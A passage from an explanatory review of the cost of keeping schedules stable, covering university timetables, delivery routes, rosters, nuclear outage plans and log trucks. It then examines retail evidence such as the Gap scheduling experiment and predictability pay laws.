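Lindahl disrupted each timetable in four ways and found the fewest changes that made it feasible again. Lindahl then raised the limit on changes by one at a time, and the solver minimized the penalty points at each limit. The process stopped when one more change brought no improvement, or at 20 changes. The table compares the repair that needed the fewest changes with the last improvement found. The medians and largest savings are calculated from the thesis's results for each timetable.

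| Disruption | Fewest changes (average) | Extra changes (median) | Points saved (median) | Points saved (largest) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One lecture can't keep its time and room | 1.1 | 1 | 3 | 124 |
| Four more courses must not overlap | 2.5 | 1 | 4 | 49 |
| A room closes for a day | 3.8 | 1 | 1 | 317 |
| A weekly time slot closes | 14.5 | 4 | 26.5 | 153 |

For the first three disruptions, the repair with the fewest changes was usually good enough. Extra changes typically lowered the score by one to four points, which is less than the penalty for a course that misses one teaching day. In a minority of cases, though, a few extra changes made the score much better. In one case, a single lecture had to move, and the best repair with one change scored 183, while three changes brought the score down to 59, the same as before the disruption. In another, one extra change reduced the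 score from 68 to 6.

The largest saving came from one of the two smallest timetables, which had 30 courses and six rooms. Closing one room for a day required at least six changes. Making only six gave a score of 409, while making 17 lowered it to 92. Eleven extra changes is a lot, but the 317-point difference could mean 317 students without a seat. A planner can't tell in advance which disruptions will allow such a large saving, so it makes sense to check what the next few changes would save.

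In Lindahl's summary, the median score after the smallest repair was between 7% and 232% worse than the original score, depending on the disruption. These percentages include damage that no repair could have avoided, so they don't measure accepted losses alone. They also exaggerate small differences when the original score is low, as in two timetables that started with only 4 points.

The original score is still a useful reference because these disruptions only remove options. If the old timetable was optimal, no repaired timetable can score better. When one lecture had to move, eight of the 21 timetables returned to their original score with at most three changes, so keeping nearly everything in place did not worsen the score.

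The stopping rule may have ended some searches before they found better schedules. In the machine breakdown example, the search would start with schedule A at two changes and find B at three. Allowing a fourth change brings no improvement, so the search would stop before reaching D. For the closed time slot, most runs ended at the cap of 20 changes, where further improvement was still likely. One timetable couldn't be repaired after losing a time slot.

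### Three semesters at Straubing

Timetables can also change a lot from one year to the next even when no disruption forces them to. Meier and colleagues studied this at the Straubing campus of the Technical University of Munich, using data from three semesters with 162 to 181 courses each. About half the courses were supposed to keep their time from a year earlier. For the two later semesters, the researchers used lecturers' requests to determine which ones. No requests were on record for winter 2024/25, so they picked half the courses at random.

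A feasible timetable needed at least 13 changes in the first semester, 8 in the second and 16 in the third. The planners considered up to 30 changes acceptable. For several limits between the minimum and 30, the researchers looked for the lowest possible penalty score for lecturers and, separately, for students. They set the penalty points using surveys of 60 lecturers and 91 students.

| Semester | Changes allowed | Best lecturer score | Best student score |
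| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Winter 2024/25 | 13 | 483 | 10,017 |
| | 20 | 349 | 9,026 |
| | 30 | 311 | 8,504 |
| Summer 2025 | 8 | 284 | 6,602 |
| | 20 | 207 | 5,458 |
| | 30 | 203 | 5,101 |
| Winter 2025/26 | 16 | 403 | 48,839 |
| | 20 | 359 | 48,646 |
| | 30 | 324 | 48,209 |
| | No limit | 320 | 47,887 |

The full loss can be calculated only for the last semester, because the others have no results without a limit. When only the minimum of 16 changes is allowed, lecturers lose 83 points (26%) and students lose 952 points (2.0%). When 30 changes are allowed, the losses are 4 points (1.3%) for lecturers and 322 points (0.7%) for students.

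A class with one lecturer adds 4 points to the lecturers' total if it takes place outside that lecturer's preferred times. The loss at 16 changes is therefore equivalent to about 21 such classes, and the loss at 30 changes is equivalent to one.

The smaller differences may not be real, because the solver stopped once it had proved a score to be within 5% of the best possible, or after eight hours. The lecturers' loss at 16 changes is too large to be explained by this. The best possible score with that limit can't be much below 383, and a score of 320 is possible without a limit on changes, so the loss is at least about 63 points. The other three losses, including the students' 2.0%, are within the 5% margin.

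The solver's errors can be large. With 16 changes allowed and the lecturer score capped at 417, one run returned a timetable with a student score of 49,417, while another found a timetable within the same limits that scored 49,037. The first run therefore missed an improvement of at least 380 points, which is more than the 322-point difference between allowing 30 changes and setting no limit.

For the two earlier semesters, the minimum number of changes has to be compared with 30 changes. Allowing only the minimum made the best lecturer score 55% worse in winter 2024/25 and 40% worse in summer 2025, and the best student score 18% and 29% worse, respectively. These differences are well outside the margin.

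The best scores for lecturers and students come from different timetables, and a university can use only one, so it also helps to compare single timetables that suit students about equally well. The researchers found three of these for winter 2025/26.

| Changes allowed | Student score | Lecturer score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 48,939 | 417 |
| 30 | 48,952 | 326 |
| No limit | 48,937 | 326 |

Allowing 30 changes instead of 16 improved the lecturers' score by 91 points with almost no effect on students. Removing the limit brought no further gain. As in Lindahl's experiments, the first few changes beyond the minimum could improve the schedule much more than later ones. In this semester, the best lecturer score improved by 13 points per change between 16 and 18 changes, but by only 1.6 between 25 and 30.

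Student scores didn't level off as lecturer scores did. In summer 2025, raising the limit on changes from 25 to 30 left the best lecturer score at 203 but improved the best student score by another 180 points. A limit set where lecturers stop gaining could therefore rule out schedules that are better for students.

None of these timetables shows what the campus chose, because the ones it used came from an earlier version of the model that combined all the objectives in one weighted sum.

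The results for winter 2024/25 also show that minimizing one group's score can make the other group's much worse. With 17 changes allowed, the timetable with the best lecturer score, 379, had a student score of 34,001 because one course had to take place on a Friday evening. Another timetable with the same change limit had a lecturer score of 383 and a student score of 11,668. This improved the student score by more than 22,000 points while worsening the lecturer score by 4, the equivalent of one class outside preferred times.

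## Costs of stability in delivery routes, crew rosters and maintenance plans

A parcel company that plans each day's routes separately may send a different driver to the same shop every day, at 9 a.m. one day and 4 p.m. the next. Customers may be unhappy with this even if each day's routes are the cheapest available. Vidal, Laporte and Matl (2019), in *A concise guide to existing and emerging vehicle routing problem variants*, note that people like to see a familiar face at regular intervals, and that drivers work better when they know what each customer needs. Familiarity matters most in home health care, where a nurse has to know the patient.

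Groër, Golden and Wasil (2008), in *The Consistent Vehicle Routing Problem*, turned these wishes into constraints. The solver plans routes for several days at once, usually five, and minimizes total travel time. Each customer must have the same driver on every day they need service. The earliest and latest arrival times at each customer may differ by no more than a set amount, and drivers can't wait outside to meet that limit.

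The consistency requirements compare the days with one another rather than with a baseline schedule. The accepted loss is the extra travel time compared with the fastest routes for the same orders without those requirements.

Companies may want other things to stay the same, such as the quantity delivered or the neighbourhood a driver works in. Vidal and colleagues mention that some firms that transport cash instead vary their routes and arrival times to make robbery harder.

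### Same driver, similar time

Groër, Golden and Wasil built their plans from a template, which is a set of routes for the customers who need more than one visit. Each day, the program removes the customers who ordered nothing and adds those who need only one visit. If a driver visits the bakery before the pharmacy on Monday, the driver does the same on every other day that both need a delivery. The template gives each repeat customer the same driver and similar arrival times. They tested the method on five simulated sets of 1,000 customers and a real set of more than 3,700.

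*The Generalized Consistent Vehicle Routing Problem* (Kovacs, Golden and colleagues, 2015) reports that the 2008 method's consistent routes cost between 6.6% and 15% more. Part of that may be due to the template, which rules out many good plans. Kovacs and colleagues used a search that repeatedly removes dozens of customers from the routes and reinserts them in better places. On 12 standard test problems with 50 to 199 customers, their plans took on average 6.2% less total travel and service time than the 2008 method's. They were also more consistent, with the largest difference in arrival times falling from 46 to 32 units on average.

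Subtracting 6.2 from the earlier figures would be wrong, since a better search might also have shortened the inconsistent routes. Den Ridder (2014) found that some of the published 2008 solutions broke the constraints, and that a relatively small increase in travel time could make the routes much more consistent.

Kovacs and colleagues also solved ten very small problems exactly, each with 10 to 12 customers and three days of deliveries, so these results contain no search error. The solver minimized a weighted sum of travel time and the largest difference in arrival times at any customer. The table shows the extra travel time compared with the fastest routes, calculated from the averages they reported.

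| Weight on arrival times | One driver: largest difference | One driver: extra travel time | Two drivers: largest difference | Two drivers: extra travel time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 3.87 | 2.4% | 5.49 | 0 |
| 10% | 3.50 | 2.4% | 3.81 | 0.2% |
| 50% | 2.24 | 3.5% | 2.03 | 1.4% |
| 80% | 0.97 | 8.4% | 0.43 | 7.1% |
| 90% | 0.20 | 17.0% | 0.08 | 11.1% |
| 99.9% | 0 | 22.2% | 0 | 14.0% |

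Raising the limit from two drivers per customer to three changed nothing. With only three days of deliveries, a limit of three rules out no plans, so the cheapest two-driver plan is also the cheapest plan overall.

Arrival times can be made much more consistent with little extra travel time. With two drivers allowed, cutting the largest difference in arrival times by nearly two thirds, from 5.49 to 2.03, adds 1.4% to travel time. Removing the last 0.43 adds about another 7 percentage points. Requiring identical arrival times adds ten times as much travel time as accepting a difference of 2.

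Making arrival times nearly identical from day to day cost even more in the larger problems, where the program needed between 2.5 and six times the usual fleet. It added vehicles because a driver who visits only one customer can arrive at the same minute every day. Improvements in consistency that stopped short of this needed few extra vehicles.

Letting two drivers share a customer improved the score by up to 6.5% in the larger problems, and allowing more than two made little further difference. The saving was greatest when customers ordered on only half of the days. When they ordered on nine days out of ten, the best routes were already similar from day to day, so switching drivers helped less. Removing the rule that each customer gets deliveries only in the morning or only in the afternoon saved more, between 10% and 15%.

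These larger results come from a search that doesn't prove its plans are optimal. When Kovacs and colleagues put most of the weight on arrival times, the search sometimes found better plans with a limit of one driver than with a higher limit. This can't happen with optimal plans, because every one-driver plan is also allowed under the higher limit. Small differences in these results therefore aren't reliable.

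### Exempting some customers, and moving the drivers' start

Kovacs and colleagues list five other studies that measured the cost of driver consistency. The maximum increases they report range from 5.2% to 12%. The 12% figure comes from Spliet (2013), where the extra cost fell by about three quarters, to 2.9%, when only 75% of customers had to keep the same driver. A delivery company could ask customers whether they care about having a regular driver, and promise one only to those who do.

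Keeping arrival times consistent costs much less when vans' departure times can vary. In a 2014 study by Kovacs, Parragh and Hartl, tightening the arrival-time limit by 60% raised costs by as much as 186% when every van had to leave the depot at a fixed time. When departure times could vary, more consistent arrivals raised costs by only 0.63% to 1.62% on average. Comparing a maximum with averages exaggerates the contrast, but the difference is still very large.

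Part of the burden of that saving falls on drivers, whose start times become less regular. If a van reaches its first regular customer at ten every day but has an extra stop before that on Tuesday, the driver has to start earlier on Tuesday. In the 2015 tests that allowed this, the standard deviation of a driver's start time was between 2.4% and 5.3% of the shift, or roughly 15 to 30 minutes of a ten-hour day. The objective doesn't penalize this variation.

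In *Routing Optimization with Generalized Consistency Requirements*, Wang, Zhen and colleagues (2022) found that a strict driver requirement can be enough to keep arrival times regular too, but enforcing both may make the routes themselves less consistent. They also found that fairly high levels of consistency don't always raise costs substantially, which agrees with the upper rows of the table above.

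### A food distributor in Chile

Most of these results come from artificial test problems. *A Case Study of Consistent Vehicle Routing Problem with Time Windows* (Lespay and Suchan, 2019) uses real orders from a distribution centre of a large Chilean food company with about 2,000 customers, many of them small convenience stores that order at irregular intervals. The company hires refrigerated trucks from outside firms, each with a driver and two assistants, so it mainly wants to use fewer trucks.

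The company already assigned each customer to one vehicle. Many customers have crowded reception areas with informal queues, where a driver who knows the person in charge tends to wait less. Lespay and Suchan kept one driver per customer over at least 25 days and required every delivery to arrive within the customer's time window. They didn't require similar arrival times, because these customers don't mind when the truck arrives within the window.

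Their plans used fewer vehicles than the company's own and delivered more orders on time. Because the company's plan was also consistent, this comparison doesn't measure the loss from consistency, but it does show that the company could improve without giving up its regular drivers. A comparison with the cheapest inconsistent routes would need to include the time that regular drivers save at the door. If an unfamiliar driver waits ten minutes longer at each of 12 stops, the route takes two hours longer, and a model that assumes equal waiting times would leave out those two hours and overstate the saving from inconsistent routes.

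### Train drivers and nurses

Rosters usually change because something has gone wrong, and the planner has little time. *The train driver recovery problem* (Rezanova and Ryan, 2010) uses driver schedules from DSB S-tog, which ran Copenhagen's suburban trains. After a disruption, the method first lets the solver reassign only the drivers and train tasks directly affected. If that doesn't produce a workable schedule, it includes more drivers or lengthens the period it can change. The neighbourhood in the Auckland timetables grows in a similar way, but here each enlargement may change another person's working day.

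In *A genetic algorithm approach to a nurse rerostering problem*, Moz and Pato (2007) used data from a Lisbon hospital to rebuild rosters after nurses reported that they couldn't work. They looked for a roster that obeyed the rules and differed as little as possible from the current one. This is the minimal perturbation problem again, so the result shows how many shifts have to change but not the accepted loss.

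An invented example, which uses the penalties from the nurse rostering competition, shows why a hospital needs both figures. In it, a nurse is ill and the ward has three options.

| Repair | Changed shifts of other nurses | Nurses affected | Penalty points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave the shift one nurse short | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Give the shift to a nurse who had asked for that day off | 1 | 1 | 10 |
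| Rearrange shifts among three nurses, respecting all requests | 4 | 3 | 0 |

If the ward chooses the second repair, its accepted loss is 10 points and it avoids three changes. But those 10 points come from one nurse losing a day off, while the third repair would slightly inconvenience three people.

Keeping a nurse on reserve, as in the model by Doneda and colleagues, avoids much of this, but the cost of repairing the roster doesn't include the nurse's standby pay. Suppose the hospital pays a reserve nurse 50 a day to be available and needs that nurse on one day in five. It then spends 250 on standby pay for each absence covered. A study that starts on the morning of the absence leaves out this spending, which makes a stable roster look cheaper than it is.

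### Refuelling nuclear reactors

Nuclear reactors must shut down periodically for refuelling and maintenance. Other power stations then have to replace the lost output, usually at a higher cost, especially in winter. The French utility EDF revises its schedule of these outages every month. Outside companies do much of the maintenance under contracts that fix the dates, so moving an outage means reorganizing their work. Dupin and Talbi (2018), in *Matheuristics to optimize maintenance scheduling and refueling of nuclear power plants*, write that EDF can still make small changes if they save enough money.

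They propose several ways to measure change. The planner can add up the weeks by which outages move, add up the squares of those weeks, or count the outages that move at all. For the last of these, their limit is

Σ (1 + *d*(*W* − 1) − *d*(*W*)) ≤ *N*

where *W* is the week in which the old plan starts an outage, and *d*(*w*) equals 1 if the new plan has started it by the end of week *w* and 0 otherwise. Suppose an outage was due to start in week 20. If it still does, *d*(19) is 0 and *d*(20) is 1, so it adds nothing to the sum. If it moves to week 23, both values are 0, and if it moves to week 18, both are 1. Either way it adds 1. The sum is therefore the number of moved outages, and each counts once, however far it moves.

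Raising *N* by one at a time gives the whole trade-off curve. Dupin and Talbi drew two such curves using data EDF released for a 2010 optimization competition. They shortened the data to 120 weeks and used average demand instead of many possible scenarios. The data contained no existing outage plan, so they created baselines with a quick approximate method.

Staying close to the baseline could add about 5% to the cost, depending heavily on how good the baseline was. The curve was steep for a poor baseline, because the solver had to move many outages to reach a cheap plan, and nearly flat for a good one. Keeping an optimal baseline adds no cost. The 5% is therefore what it can cost to stay close to a mediocre plan, as with the depot described earlier, which kept its expensive roster. EDF's loss would be smaller if its actual plans are better than these baselines, which they may be.

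Dupin and Talbi therefore recommend that EDF let the solver freely move outages that are several years away, since these have no firm contracts yet. By the time their dates have to be firm, the plan will be a good one to stay close to. Planners at EDF had instead narrowed the range of dates for each outage to make the problem easier to solve, which Dupin and Talbi estimate raised costs by about 1%.

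Penalizing moved outages also made the problem much faster to solve. Without a penalty, 15 shortened problems took at least 5,770 seconds in total, with one run stopped after an hour before it had finished. With a penalty, all 15 took 417 seconds. Many outage plans cost almost the same, so a solver that minimizes only cost has to work through large numbers of them to prove which is best. The penalty helps by ranking some of these plans above others. The near-ties also help explain why the utility can sometimes keep its schedule stable at little extra cost, since it can do so whenever one of the many good plans is close to the baseline.

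### A choice of plans for log trucks

In Canadian forestry, trucks carry logs from cutting sites to mills, often on roads with no alternative route. Abdellaoui, Benabbou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to recover*, report that a closed road, a breakdown or some other event spoils part of the plan almost every week. The dispatchers at their partner company wanted to choose from several new plans, ranging from the most stable to the cheapest, rather than have a program choose one for them. They might keep nearly everything in place after a minor disruption, but change many drivers' plans if the saving were large.

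The program first finds the smallest number of changes that makes the plan feasible, which takes seconds. It then finds the cheapest plan with at most that many changes and repeats the search with higher limits. Each search takes up to three minutes and the dispatcher gets the results within 15, so the program can try only a few limits. A small model, trained over the weekend on simulated disruptions to the coming week's plan, chooses which limit to try next.

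The tests used 20 real weekly plans from late 2024 and early 2025, with 36 to 88 trucks, and ten simulated disruptions per week. The table compares the trained model with two simpler ways of choosing the limits.

| How the program chooses the next limit | Runs that found a useful new plan | Routing cost of the cheapest plan, compared with before the disruption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evenly spaced limits | 32.7% | +6.34% |
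| Halfway between two earlier limits | 48.2% | +7.05% |
| Trained model | 70.6% | +3.35% |

The 3.35% cost increase includes the cost of the disruption, so it doesn't measure the loss accepted for stability. It also leaves out the penalty for wood that never reaches a mill, so a plan that delivers less can look cheaper. Abdellaoui and colleagues don't report how much more the most stable plan cost than the cheapest one.

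The last column shows how much the search affects cost. All three methods dealt with the same kinds of disruption and had the same amount of time, yet their cheapest plans differed by up to 3.7 percentage points. A company that used the second method might blame the disruption for costs that a better search would have avoided.

Even the cheapest plan in the menu may not be the cheapest possible, because the highest limit on changes that the program tries equals the number of movements in the old plan. Replacing a movement counts as two changes, so if the old plan has 600 movements, the program can replace at most 300 of them and would miss a cheaper plan that replaced 400.

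The company's dispatchers said the system would fill a long-standing gap, but it isn't in use. It requires the location of every truck, and many forestry firms still depend on radio calls. If a firm adopted the system, it could use the plans its dispatchers picked to help set a change penalty, as described earlier.

### Losses by setting

The table includes the timetables at Straubing from the previous section.

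| Setting | What had to stay stable | Compared with | Loss | Data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delivery, Kovacs and colleagues | One driver per customer | Cheapest routes with any drivers | 2.4% of travel time | Ten small artificial problems, solved exactly |
| Delivery, Kovacs and colleagues | One driver and identical arrival times | Cheapest routes with any drivers | 22% of travel time | The same ten problems |
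| Delivery, Groër, Golden and Wasil | One driver and similar arrival times | Routes without these requirements | 6.6% to 15% | Approximate solutions |
| Delivery, Spliet | One driver for every customer, or for 75% of them | Routes with any drivers | 12%, or 2.9% | Results cited by Kovacs and colleagues |
| University timetable, Meier and colleagues | At most 30 changes | No limit on changes | 1.3% of lecturers' points, 0.7% of students' points | Real courses, differences within the solver's margin |
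| Nuclear outages, Dupin and Talbi | Few moved outages | Cheapest plan | Up to about 5% of cost | Simplified company data, artificial baselines |
| Log trucks, Abdellaoui and colleagues | Nothing (cheapest plan in the menu) | Plan before the disruption | 3.35% of routing cost, not an accepted loss | Real weekly plans, simulated disruptions |

These figures are losses that researchers calculated for different amounts of stability. No organization in these studies had to decide whether to accept them.

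An average of the rows would be meaningless because the percentages refer to travel time, penalty points and production costs, and some are averages while others are the worst case found. The log-truck figure doesn't measure stability. Even rows with the same units can't be averaged meaningfully. The first two come from the same ten problems, but their average of about 12% describes neither requirement. A researcher could raise or lower it by adding stricter or more lenient requirements to the tests.

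## Effects of schedule changes on the people who carry them out

Most of the losses reported so far come from models in which people work equally well under any schedule. If the solver moves a cashier from Tuesday morning to Thursday night, the cashier's output in the model stays the same. But late changes might make people slower, less careful or more likely to quit. A schedule with a lower calculated cost could then be more expensive to carry out, and keeping the old one would lose less than the model shows, or nothing.

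Even a small effect on people can be enough for this to happen. Suppose a clothes shop uses 500 hours of labour a week at $15 an hour and takes $62,500 in sales. After the manager has posted the schedule, a new forecast arrives, and the solver finds a revised schedule that needs only 490 hours. Keeping the posted schedule has an accepted loss of $150, or 2% of the wage bill. If the shop keeps 40 cents of each dollar of sales after paying for the goods, a 0.6% fall in sales also costs it $150, so the revision is worthwhile only if it reduces sales by less than 0.6%.

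Zeynep Ton, who studies retail at MIT, argues that managers give too much weight to costs that are easy to measure. A manager would hardly notice a 0.6% drop in one week's sales, but would see ten fewer staff hours on the payroll straight away. *Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales* (Williams, Lambert and colleagues, 2018) uses Ton's argument to help explain why shops keep unstable schedules that may be losing them money.

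### How late changes cost money

In an experiment at the clothing chain Gap, research assistants interviewed store managers every two weeks. One manager said that even a small change to a promotion meant replacing every sign in the shop before it opened, so restocking had to wait. Delays like this can lose sales, because customers may hear that an item has sold out when it is still in the building.

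People who move between shifts also have to relearn what each one involves. Equitable Growth's *New research explains how better-quality work schedules increase U.S. retail workers' productivity* cites a manager interviewed for the study, who said that someone who works every Tuesday knows about the Tuesday promotion and which signs to put up. In delivery, a regular driver's familiarity with each customer helps in the same way.

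Irregular hours can make people late, because start times are harder to remember and may not fit the bus timetable. When someone arrives late, colleagues may have to skip breaks or stay longer, and the shop pays for the extra time.

In Gap's staff survey, 49% of part-time employees had a second job, so people often said they couldn't stay late when managers asked. Absences also cause schedule changes, since a manager has to replace anyone who calls in sick. Finding many changes and many absences in the same shop therefore doesn't show which causes which.

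Williams and colleagues also cite Kesavan and Kuhnen's 2017 study of a department store chain, which linked unstable schedules to higher staff turnover, even among highly productive employees. Turnover from all causes may have cost that chain as much as 20% of its payroll. At Gap, managers usually had only 8 to 12 hours to train each new employee, and some new employees marked down new stock by mistake.

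These accounts explain how changes can cost money, but they don't show how much. For that, the experiment is more useful.

### The Gap experiment

On October 1, 2015, Gap made two changes in all its US stores. Managers had to publish schedules two weeks ahead, and they could no longer give people on-call shifts, which a store might cancel a few hours before they started. The experiment ran from November 2015 to August 2016 in 28 stores around San Francisco and Chicago. Nine stores served as controls, and 19 were assigned to add five more practices:

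- an app that let employees swap shifts without involving a manager, and let managers offer extra shifts
- standard start and end times for shifts across the store
- more consistent days and times for each employee from week to week
- a "soft guarantee" of at least 20 hours a week for a core group of part-time employees
- extra staff at set times, at no cost to the store's own budget, in 13 stores where the researchers' analysis suggested that this would raise sales

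The researchers assigned 25 of the stores at random, after matching them by sales and number of employees. The other three had helped develop the practices in a trial earlier in 2015 and stayed in the treatment group. All the managers agreed to take part before they knew which group their store would be in.

Schedules became only slightly more stable. The table compares weeks in which a store used the new practices with all other weeks.

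| Measure | With the new practices | Without them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shifts that started at least 15 minutes off schedule | 18% | 17% |
| Shifts that ended at least 15 minutes off schedule | 34% | 40% |
| Shifts with either kind of change | 41% | 46% |
| Chance that two of a person's scheduled shifts start in the same hour | 34% | 29% |
| Chance that two of a person's scheduled shifts end in the same hour | 35% | 30% |

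The difference in start times in the first row isn't statistically significant. The first three rows include changes that employees made themselves, such as leaving early, as well as changes that managers imposed.

The business results were larger. *Doing Well by Doing Good* (2022), the journal paper on the experiment, reports that productivity rose by 5.1%, as sales rose by 3.3% and labour fell by 1.8%. These are intent-to-treat estimates, so every store counts in the group it was assigned to, whether or not its manager followed the practices. Comparing stores by how closely they followed the practices could make the practices look better than they are, because well-run stores might follow them more closely.

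Equitable Growth, which helped fund the research, also gives an estimate of 16.4% after adjusting for how closely stores followed the practices. That adjustment requires further assumptions, so 5.1% is the safer figure.

### A 7% rise and a 3.3% rise

The 2018 report gave increases of 7% in median sales and 5% in productivity. The 2022 paper describes the same experiment, so it doesn't independently confirm those results. Its 3.3% figure is an intent-to-treat estimate, while the 7% is the change in the median. A median can rise by more than an average if the largest values rise by less.

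The two productivity figures almost agree, but labour fell in the 2022 paper, while the other figures imply that it rose. If sales rise by 7% and sales per hour by 5%, hours must rise by about 2%. This estimate is rough because it combines a median with what may be an average, but it fits the UChicago News article. *Stable scheduling increases sales and employee productivity, study finds* reports that managers in the treatment stores could often use slightly more payroll hours.

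The 2018 report also estimated that the 19 treatment stores took in an extra $2.9 million in revenue over 35 weeks, out of which Gap still had to pay for the clothes it sold. The only direct expense of the practices was about $31,200 for extra staff. Williams and colleagues had no good estimate of the time that managers and employees spent on introducing the practices, so they couldn't calculate an exact return.

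Equitable Growth attributes the fall in labour to fewer late arrivals and less of the extra work they cause, rather than to cuts in scheduled hours. But Williams and colleagues found that in the second quarter of 2016, employees in treatment stores worked about 90 minutes less per week than those in control stores. About half of the part-time employees who answered the survey wanted more hours, so some of Gap's saving may have been pay they wanted to earn.

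Managers took on some of the disruption themselves. One went in at 2 a.m. because it seemed unfair to ask anyone else. If Gap's labour figures leave out hours like these, the saving is smaller than it appears.

### Why the experiment can't isolate predictability

The control stores also published schedules two weeks ahead and stopped using on-call shifts, so the comparison excludes any benefit from those two changes, even though they gave people the most advance notice of when they would work. The 5.1% is the effect of adding the other practices to these two.

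Those practices did several things at once. Extra staff can raise sales even if everyone's hours are irregular, because customers get help sooner. The extra staff cost only about $2,400 per store that received them, but the researchers had chosen times when they expected more staff to increase sales. The 20-hour guarantee gave some people more work as well as steadier work. The app made changes easier, since employees could use it to give away shifts the manager had already posted.

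Treatment stores may have become more productive partly because they kept experienced employees. Overall turnover didn't fall, but in preliminary results the average employee who left a treatment store had 10.8 months less experience than before. Lambert told UChicago News that this helped productivity, because senior employees know more about the products and procedures. It isn't clear whether they stayed for the regular hours, the guaranteed hours or the control over swaps.

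The researchers could have separated these effects by testing each practice in a different group of stores. But randomly assigning 25 stores to five practices and a control would have put only about four in each group, too few to reliably detect effects of a few percent.

*The Impact of Schedule Consistency on Shift Worker Productivity* (Lu, Du and Peng, 2022) examines consistency separately from predictability. Consistency means working the same hours or days as before, while predictability depends on how far ahead people know their schedule. A cashier who works different hours every week but learns them a month ahead has a predictable schedule that isn't consistent.

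The data cover more than 1.2 million shopping baskets and 126 cashiers at a local grocery chain. Productivity is the number of items a cashier processed per second.

| Kind of consistency | Average gain, all cashiers | Average gain, new employees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same hours of the day | 0.95% | 3.39% |
| Same days of the week | 1.63% | 7.93% |

Managers didn't assign hours at random, and they may have given regular shifts to people who were already fast. Lu and colleagues adjusted for permanent differences between cashiers, changes in each cashier's productivity over time, and the hour, day, checkout and workload. A temporary problem could still affect both shifts and productivity. For example, exams could tire a student and limit the shifts they can work. The estimates are therefore weaker evidence of cause than a randomized experiment would provide, though they are much more specific.

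New employees at the grocer gained the most from regular shifts, but at Gap the schedules of the longest-serving employees improved the most. Variation in weekly hours, relative to the average, fell by 4% for an employee with average experience and by 6% for one with 50 months of experience. A shop that rewards long service with regular hours may therefore give them to the people whose speed depends on them least, though this may still be worthwhile if those people stay longer.

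### The case for calling people in late

Some employers schedule at short notice because customers don't arrive on a fixed timetable. Lu and colleagues cite research that found matching staff to customer traffic was a major factor in store performance, and they report that many executives oppose scheduling laws for this reason.

At Gap, however, changes in customer traffic explained only 30% of the variation in weekly payroll hours. Store managers blamed much of the rest on head office. One expected a shipment of 250 boxes and received 11. Another had four days' notice of a visit by senior managers and added 100 to 150 hours of work to prepare for it. Keeping the old schedule wouldn't have lost customers in such cases, so the better remedy would be earlier notice of visits and accurate shipment figures.

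UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Stable scheduling in retail is good for business and workers* goes further and attributes most of the fluctuation to corporate decisions. The 30% figure doesn't prove this, because the other 70% includes every cause except traffic, such as employees calling in sick. The interviews support the claim that head office caused many changes, but they don't measure what share it caused.

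Evidence from restaurants is more favourable to short notice. Kamalahmadi, Yu and Zhou (2021), in *Call to Duty*, analysed 1,444,044 transactions from 25 restaurants in a US chain. Giving servers short notice of a shift, usually two days, didn't harm their productivity overall. But productivity fell by 4.4% when managers assigned the work on the day itself, possibly because servers made less effort to sell extra items. INFORMS's *New Research Shows Unpredictable Work Schedules Impact Restaurant Revenue* (2021) describes the servers given same-day work as those asked by their managers to stay past the end of their shift.

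A restaurant may still be right to ask a server to work extra hours. If the server would normally bring in $500 during those hours, a 4.4% drop costs $22 in sales. The restaurant is better off with the less enthusiastic server if it would otherwise have to turn away customers who would spend $200.

Kamalahmadi and colleagues put both effects into a scheduling model. In a case study, managers who used same-day scheduling heavily could raise expected profit by up to 1% if they scheduled more servers in advance. This figure is a model estimate, whereas Gap's stores tried their new practices in operation. It doesn't imply that managers should stop using same-day shifts.

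For this chain, a frozen period of about two days would avoid most of the measured harm to productivity, but it may not be enough for the servers. Someone who has to rearrange childcare at two days' notice may sell just as much and still be much worse off, and transaction records wouldn't show it.

### Paying people for late changes

Some US scheduling laws compensate staff for late changes. They typically set a minimum period of notice and require employers to pay staff extra for changes made with less notice, which is known as predictability pay. Williams and colleagues report that San Francisco, Seattle, New York City, Emeryville in California, and the states of Oregon and New York had passed scheduling laws by early 2018. Lu and colleagues mention a federal bill from December 2019 that also included extra pay for last-minute changes by the employer.

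San Francisco's rules for retail chains took effect in October 2015. Besides predictability pay, they require two weeks' notice and a good-faith estimate of each employee's schedule. Employers must also offer extra hours to their part-time staff before hiring anyone new.

The Gap experiment offers a little evidence about the effects of such rules. Many managers doubted that they could plan two weeks ahead, but they published nearly 90% of schedules on time in the first three quarters of 2016. When the study ended, Gap cut the notice period to ten days except in stores that San Francisco's law covered, so the law seems to have preserved four days of notice there. The experiment can't show how the law affected sales or wages, because the law covered only five of the stores and the others were giving two weeks' notice anyway.

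Under a hypothetical predictability pay rule, an employer owes one extra hour's pay for moving a shift without shortening it, and half pay for each hour it cancels. An employee who earns $18 an hour has a six-hour shift starting at noon on Friday, and the manager changes it on Wednesday.

| Change | Pay for hours worked | Predictability pay | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $108 | $0 | $108 |
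| Shift starts at 2 p.m. instead | $108 | $18 | $126 |
| Last two hours cancelled | $72 | $18 | $90 |
| Whole shift cancelled | $0 | $54 | $54 |

Under this rule, cancelling an hour saves the employer $9 instead of $18. A solver will cancel too many hours if its penalty weights leave out the $9 the employer still pays.

The harm to the employee can be much larger or smaller than the payment. If the shift moves to 2 p.m., a parent who has already spent $50 on childcare that no longer covers the shift is still $32 worse off after receiving the extra $18. A colleague with no plans that day is $18 better off. An employee who wants more hours may welcome an extra shift at short notice.

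Any fixed notice period also creates an abrupt cutoff for payment. Under a 14-day rule, the employer pays for a change made 13 days ahead but not for one made 15 days ahead, although the inconvenience is nearly the same. The payment goes to the person whose shift changed, even if part of the harm falls on a colleague who has to work alone.

Some harm builds up over many changes. Lu and colleagues cite survey research from Harvard's SHIFT project that found unpredictable and inconsistent schedules contributed far more to poor health than low wages did. The hour's pay owed for each change isn't an estimate of that harm, so an employer can pay everything it owes and still choose schedules whose harm to workers outweighs the savings.

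### When managers override the schedule

Gap's software kept producing new schedules throughout the experiment. The operations department set each store's labour hours from a sales forecast, and the software distributed those hours among the people who had said they were available. Managers often edited these schedules because the software did not account for employees' skills. It also had no simple way to reuse last week's schedule, so a manager who wanted to repeat it had to override the new one.

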